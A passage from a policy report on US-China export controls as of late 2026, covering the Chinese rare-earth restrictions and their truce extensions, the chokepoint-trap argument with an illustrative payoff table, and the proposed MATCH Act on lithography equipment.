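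Both Chinese suspensions were due to end in November 2026. On November 9, a day before the October rules would have come back, the Ministry of Commerce extended their suspension by two months, to January 10, 2027. *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes this as part of a wider extension of the trade truce while the two governments negotiate a lasting deal. Washington also formalised the truce extension, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). On November 24, the week after another meeting between Trump and Xi, the ministry extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until January 27.

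Much of China's export control system stayed in force during the truce. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, confirms that the ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in place. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 licence requirements for seven rare earths also remain. An American carmaker that needs dysprosium magnets therefore still needs Beijing's permission for each shipment.

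### How much the chip controls explain

Some of China's mineral controls can be read as replies to American chip controls. The gallium and germanium licences came days after the Netherlands, under American pressure, announced new controls on ASML's machines, and the December 2024 ban came a day after new American chip rules. The April 2025 controls, however, answered tariffs. *Weaponizing Interdependence*, a 2026 essay by Setser, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the rare-earth controls and China's refusal to buy American farm goods as parts of one campaign against the tariffs, which got many of them rolled back.

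China's use of rare earths as a weapon also predates the chip controls. In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had rammed two of its coast guard ships, and rare earths soon stopped arriving from China. Beijing denied imposing an embargo. At the time Ifri, a French research institute, noted that China had cut its total export quota for the year by 40 per cent, so the shortfall might have had nothing to do with the trawler. Evidence collected in ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* makes that explanation hard to sustain, because a dwindling quota doesn't usually disrupt exports so suddenly. All 31 rare-earth trading firms that answered a Japanese government survey reported obstacles to exports, and respondents said these worsened in the days after September 21, when customs enforcement suddenly changed.

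So Beijing understood that it could use rare earths as leverage eight years before the ZTE ban, but it lacked an open, lawful way to do so. Farrell regards the move from unexplained port delays to published rules as the real change in Chinese practice.

*Driven to Self-Reliance* (2025), which Farrell and Newman wrote with Yeling Tan of Oxford and Mark Dallas of Union College, argues that American controls brought that change about. A footnote presents the 2020 Export Control Law as a response to American coercion, on the grounds that China would have updated its laws sooner had it seen the coercion coming. The chronology doesn't support this. The Ministry of Commerce began work on the law in 2016 and published a draft in June 2017, ten months before the ZTE ban, according to Steptoe's *China's First Export Control Statute May Be Around the Corner*. That draft already covered foreign-made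 goods with more than a certain share of controlled Chinese content. The ministry gave administrative reasons for the law, saying that the existing regulations had weak legal authority, that the newest dated from 2007, and that officials couldn't enforce them properly. Some American influence on the drafting is possible, since Washington had briefly restricted ZTE in March 2016.

The processing ban has a similar history. Reuters' *China bans export of rare earths processing tech over national security* (2023) reported that the December 2023 order added magnet technology to an existing ban on extraction and separation technology. According to Fastmarkets' *China adds technology, machinery for rare earth magnet production*, even the ban on magnet technology formalised restrictions that had operated for many years.

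*Driven to Self-Reliance* is much stronger on disconnection, its main subject. It starts from a disagreement among Chinese ministries about foreign technology. The Ministry of Commerce, for instance, saw mostly gains from globalization, while the army saw mostly danger. An unexpected event that exposes a weakness can settle such a dispute by giving everyone the same reason to change course. To look for such turning points, Tan and colleagues tracked two groups of words in 482,220 articles on technology and innovation from official Chinese newspapers between 2005 and 2021. Terms such as "network security" became far more common after the Snowden disclosures began in June 2013. Use of terms such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance" jumped in April 2018, the month of the ZTE ban. Before 2018, only newspapers focused on security had carried much concern about being cut off. Afterwards, the concern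 spread to general, economic and technical papers.

The timing also counts against some rival explanations. The balance of power between two countries doesn't shift in a month. The coverage didn't change immediately when Xi took over the party in late 2012, and in March 2013 he was still calling for more technological exchange with foreigners. He began to talk about network security that August, after Snowden's disclosures.

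Some of the jump in 2018 must come from newspapers covering the ZTE ban, since "chokepoint" is the natural word for what had happened to the company. The policy record is better evidence of a change of course, because party and government documents took up the same terms and Beijing created central bodies to run technology policy. Even so, the Snowden disclosures had caused much of that change before any chip controls existed. A national innovation policy of 2016 already aimed to end foreign control over core technologies. The newspaper data stop in 2021, before the controls of October 2022, and they concern self-reliance rather than retaliation.

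Medeiros and Polk trace China's new tools to a wider set of causes: the Huawei listing, Western sanctions over Hong Kong and Xinjiang, the 2022 sanctions on Russia, and the October 2022 chip controls, which they call a watershed. But their database starts in 2018, so it can't show whether China would have built some of these tools anyway.

On this evidence, the chip controls triggered the gallium and germanium measures. They also hastened China's search for self-reliance and probably the completion of its export control system, both of which had begun earlier. American controls were also a model for China's own rules. The 2017 draft covered foreign goods based on their Chinese content, as the older American rule did based on American content. The October 2025 rules added a test based on the technology used to make the goods, five years after Washington had applied such a test to Huawei. The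 chip controls did not create China's hold on rare-earth processing, without which none of these rules would pose a threat. "Retaliate" is therefore accurate for part of what China did. The rest looks more like a rising power equipping itself at a pace set by American policy.

### Bargaining leverage or lasting control

Medeiros and Polk suspect that China wants more from its export controls than leverage, which could make it less willing to trade them away. They think Beijing is starting to use the controls to keep other countries dependent on Chinese technology, extend its authority abroad and protect its own industries' lead. Their main evidence is from early 2025, when China proposed restricting technology for making battery materials and required licences for tungsten and four other minerals. The mineral controls applied to every country, although China's dispute was with the United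 States. Medeiros and Polk word their claims cautiously ("may be", "appears"), and they wrote before the April controls.

Events since then fit both motives. Beijing has used the October 2025 rules and the gallium ban to bargain, and it renews the pauses for only two months at a time to keep the threat alive during negotiations. It has kept the processing ban and the April licences, which do the most to preserve its position and inform it about its customers. Wong and Jennings reported in 2026, in *China and Japan aren't talking. Will their rare earth trade go quiet?*, that China had also placed limited controls on critical minerals for Japan during a new political dispute.

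Farrell, again writing alone, sees limits to this power. China is new to open economic coercion and doesn't yet know what it can get away with. Nobody could retaliate when the United States began, but China faces a rival that knows technology supply chains well and has many ways of retaliating. In October 2025 he thought Beijing was better placed than Washington to plan ahead, because the Trump administration had removed more than half the staff of the National Security Council, which used to coordinate such decisions. But American officials had made serious mistakes even when that system worked, and he expected Chinese officials to make mistakes too.

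China's leverage is also narrower than America's. Setser notes that Beijing used minerals and market access to fight the tariffs but didn't use its large holdings of US government bonds, which suggests that the bonds are hard to use as a weapon. Medeiros and Polk add that a weak domestic economy makes Chinese leaders wary of scaring off foreign investors.

The licensing system may push customers away. Companies and governments in Europe, Japan, India and South Korea have objected to the amount of commercial information that Chinese officials demand. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, expects their resistance to speed up the development of rare-earth supply chains outside China. Critics of the American controls have long given a similar warning, that the controls would drive customers to chips made without American technology.

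## The economic security dilemma and the case for restraint

By late 2026 the United States and China could each close important chokepoints to the other. In "The Chokepoint Trap", published in Foreign Affairs that October, Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan argue that when many countries build up this power at once, all of them become less safe.

### How the trap works

The essay starts from a change in how governments see the world economy. In Farrell's summary, most governments and companies a decade ago saw global supply chains mainly as a source of efficiency. They now hold what the essay calls the chokepoint view, in which a great power should control as many chokepoints as it can and deny them to its rivals. Farrell finds versions of this view in the Trump and Biden administrations and in Xi's China. His exception among the major economic powers is the European Union, which is attached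 to the older view and splits the relevant authority between Brussels and national governments.

The chokepoint view makes sense for any one government, because controlling another chokepoint abroad lets it threaten rivals in one more way, and having another supplier at home makes it less vulnerable to their threats. But rivals who see the new capability can't be sure what it is for, so they build their own. The essay faults policymakers for concentrating on "capabilities rather than strategy", meaning that they focus on who can cut off whom and neglect how other governments will react.

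The political scientist Robert Jervis made the same argument about armaments decades ago, calling it the security dilemma. David Bulman and Matt Ferchen, who both study China's economic relations, independently extended it to trade. In their economic security dilemma, each state's efforts to secure its supply chains make other states feel threatened and respond in kind, which leaves them all less secure.

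Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when states could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Supply chains meet both conditions to some degree. A stockpile of dysprosium threatens nobody, but a Chinese lithography industry would protect China from an embargo and also deprive Washington of leverage. An export licensing office that can cut off supplies to weapons makers can also cut them off to a car factory and shut it down. Because a chokepoint loses its value as customers find substitutes, the state that controls it is tempted to use it while it still works.

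### Fear and gain

Whether restraint can work depends on why states build chokepoint power. The table uses payoffs invented for this report for two states that each choose to build that power or hold back. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| What the two states do | If building always pays | If states build only out of fear |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A builds, B holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
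| A holds back, B builds | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both build | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The two columns differ only in what a state gets by building alone. If that is worth 4, each state does better by building, whatever the other does. They end up with 1 each, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If building alone is worth only 2, because duplicate factories and lost trade cost more than the leverage brings in, neither state wants to build while the other holds back. In this game, called a stag hunt, each will still build if it expects the other to, since 1 is better than 0.

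When fear drives a build-up, information can be enough to stop it. If A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B will hold back, A does better on average by building (1.4) than by holding back (1.2). At 60 per cent, A does better by holding back (1.8) than by building (1.6). Advance notice of new rules, or matching suspensions of old ones, could shift expectations that far.

Reassurance does nothing when each state scores one point more by building than by holding back, however much it trusts the other. Restraint then requires a penalty of more than one point for building, or a long relationship in which each state can detect and punish cheating. Mutual restraint also fails when just one state has this incentive. If A gains by building regardless and B would build only out of fear, B builds because it knows that A will.

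The essay describes threatened states responding in kind, which suggests that they act out of fear, but the record is more mixed. Jake Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead in certain technologies, which was a reason to restrict China whatever it did, and Medeiros and Polk suspect that Beijing also wants lasting control. But each government suspended its newest controls in late 2025 once the other agreed to do the same. Those controls seem to have come from fear and bargaining, motives that a deal can address. The older American chip controls and the Chinese ban on exporting processing technology look more like attempts to gain an advantage, and neither government has offered to drop them.

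### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, offers a test of these ideas. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House on April 2, 2026. The Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), followed on April 13, with the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer among its sponsors.

Farrell describes its aim as stopping ASML and Tokyo Electron from selling China deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation of lithography before EUV. Tokyo Electron actually makes other chipmaking tools. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon as targets alongside ASML. The bill as introduced would have banned DUV exports to all of China and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Baumgartner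 then put a revised text to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which works in four steps:

1. Within 90 days, officials list "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools and components that China can't make in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The list must include certain tools that the text specifies.
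2. American diplomats ask the allies that make such equipment to refuse nearly all sales of it to China, and to require licences for servicing tools in China's advanced chip factories.
3. After 240 days, officials either certify to Congress that every one of these allies has complied or name those that haven't. The Commerce Department can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. The department imposes American controls on equipment from the allies that officials have named.

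These controls could cover any foreign tool that contains any controlled American content. That threshold is stricter than the usual American one, and even than the one in China's October 2025 rare-earth rules. The servicing requirement may matter as much as the sales ban. It covers repairs, software updates, training and remote advice, so it could hamper the use of machines that Chinese factories already own. Existing factories in China owned by companies from countries such as South Korea are exempt.

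*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), a page from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, records that the committee advanced the bill on April 22. The bill was still not law in early December. Its supporters plan to attach it to the annual defence authorization act, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

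The Dutch government vehemently opposes the MATCH Act. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might become unable to do any business in China, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). By December 4 the prime minister, Rob Jetten, had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), quoted the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, as saying, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

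Under the bill, China can earn relief only by catching up, whereas Washington may lift its controls on an ally's equipment once that ally adopts its own. Except for the tools the bill names, equipment stops counting as a key chokepoint once China can make something comparable in volume. A Chinese government that wants the restrictions gone can therefore build the machines itself or wait five years for the law to expire. ASML also warns that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking, though it has an interest in the matter because about a fifth of its sales this year come from China.

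Supporters of the bill can reasonably reply that China is already trying to build these machines. Its drive for self-reliance began before the chip controls. If China will continue whatever Washington does, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building in either column of the table.

The reply is weaker on retaliation, where Beijing can still decide how to respond. Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in the New Yorker article that Farrell quotes, suggests that China might withhold rare earths if ASML gave up its remaining sales there. Beijing has suspended its broadest rare-earth rules but could reinstate them. In April the State Council also issued regulations allowing countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside their own countries. The regulations came five days after Baumgartner introduced the bill, probably too soon to be a response to it, but they give Beijing a legal basis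 for retaliating.

Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, argues that without these tools China won't be able to make its own chips "for years to come." Even on that estimate, the bill would only delay China, and Washington would risk its supply of magnets and the goodwill of the Dutch government. The Dutch enforce the ban on EUV sales, which is the more valuable of the two restrictions.

### What restraint would require

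Farrell and Newman recommended restraint before most of these controls existed. Their Foreign Affairs essay "Chained to Globalization", from late 2019, argues that it is too late for decoupling, the deliberate cutting of economic and technological ties between two countries, because production had spread across so many borders that governments couldn't untangle it without enormous damage. Farrell and Newman thought governments would have to manage their shared vulnerability, somewhat as the nuclear powers had learned to do, though they offered a direction more than a plan. Their argument against decoupling has held up better for whole economies than for single products, since the United States and China have now cut many of their ties in advanced chips.

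Their 2022 comment in Nature, "Weak links in finance and supply chains are easily weaponized", makes the more concrete proposal that researchers map where economic networks depend on a few firms or places, a task that somebody could fund and check. With a good map, Washington might have known which car factories would stop without Chinese magnets. But the map would be equally useful to a government choosing targets, and Beijing is already compiling one from the licence applications it receives.

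"The New Economic Security State" (2023) examines how the US government is organized. American agencies developed when economic policy and national security were largely separate, and Farrell and Newman want institutions that understand supply chains well enough to handle both. Better-informed officials might foresee retaliation, but they might also become better at coercion, and expertise alone does not make a government show restraint.

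In *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), Farrell and Newman combined the earlier call for stronger institutions with limits on the use of coercion, and looked to détente and arms control as models. This proposal goes furthest towards solving the dilemma but is the least specific. Nuclear negotiators could count missiles and destroy them, but nobody is going to dismantle TSMC or China's separation plants. In September 2026 Newman named two sources of American power to Krugman, centralized markets and legal authority over them. Negotiators could plausibly limit only the legal authority.

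An agreement might, for example, require several months' notice before a new export control, or forbid controls on foreign goods with only a trace of domestic content. Each side could easily check the other's published rules. Slow licensing is much harder to police, because an official can delay a shipment of magnets for weeks without changing any rule, as Japan's importers discovered in 2010. The current truce, the nearest thing to economic arms control so far, pauses published rules but lets each government process the remaining licences as slowly as it likes.

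### Three objections to restraint

Edward Fishman, who directs the Council on Foreign Relations' centre for geoeconomics, also sees an economic arms race. In *The Age of Economic Warfare*, he notes that each American president this century has imposed sanctions at roughly twice the rate of his predecessor, and that the number of trade restrictions enacted worldwide more than tripled between 2019 and 2024. But he thinks the race has a deeper cause than governments' habits of thought, which is that the world economy was built for the 1990s, when the United States had no serious competitor. He expects it to keep fragmenting until a new order replaces it, which might be managed globalization, rival blocs or pure deal-making. On this view, a country that holds back in the meantime stays exposed, so it should use chokepoints with discipline.

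Discipline requires a strict standard for what counts as a chokepoint. Under one such standard, a single country or a close coalition must dominate the market, the target must lack short-term substitutes, and the restriction must hurt the target far more than the country imposing it. DUV lithography easily meets the second condition, at least for the best machines. It meets the first only while the Dutch and Japanese cooperate, and the third only if China doesn't cut off rare earths. Fishman's approach could therefore lead to the same caution about the MATCH Act as Farrell and Newman's. The two approaches differ on whether one government's discipline is enough. Even a carefully chosen control shows the target how exposed it is, and the target will prepare for careless controls too.

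Chokepoints might also help prevent war. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) raise the possibility that Dutch lithography machines could deter a war over Taiwan that aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons would not. An invasion would probably stop TSMC's factories and lead Western governments to cut off China's supply of chipmaking tools and repairs, so China would have a great deal to lose.

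If this is right, it is a reason to have chokepoints but not to close them in peacetime. The threat to stop selling and servicing DUV machines can deter an invasion only while ASML still sells and services them. The MATCH Act would remove that threat in advance, and the existing ban on the best chips already reduces what China would lose if TSMC stopped production. Advocates of denial can answer that fewer advanced chips would leave China with a weaker military, less able to invade. Restrictions may make an invasion both harder and less damaging to China's economy, and nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger.

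The most serious objection concerns AI. The committee text of the MATCH Act describes AI as "transforming military affairs and the balance of power". If a lead in AI is decisive, the payoff for building alone might be 40 instead of 4, and the penalty needed to prevent it rises from just over 1 point to just over 37. The threat of later punishment also deters little if the winner can stop the loser from carrying it out.

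In "Spirals of Delusion", a 2022 Foreign Affairs essay, Farrell, Newman and the political scientist Jeremy Wallace doubted that AI was a race with a winner. They expected it to affect democracies and autocracies differently. In a democracy, it could worsen polarization. A dictator already has trouble learning what people think, because citizens hide their opinions and officials report what their superiors want to hear. An AI system trained on such information can make the leader's mistakes look objective. More AI could then make an autocracy more confident and less competent, which would be dangerous but would hardly mean it had won.

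The essay came out shortly before ChatGPT, when governments mostly used AI to sort and predict. Its point about dictators remains plausible for systems that monitor or forecast public opinion. But AI now writes software, proves theorems, finds security flaws and helps develop its successors. None of this depends on what Chinese citizens are willing to tell their government. Code, for example, can be tested by running it. Progress since 2022 has therefore weakened the essay as an argument against denying China chips.

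It hasn't shown that a lead in AI would be decisive. A lead would be decisive only if the leading country could turn better AI into military or economic power before its rival caught up, and the rival didn't stop it. If Chinese leaders also come to believe that a lead in AI is decisive, they will have much stronger reasons to restrict rare earth exports in response to a law like the MATCH Act than they had in response to tariffs.
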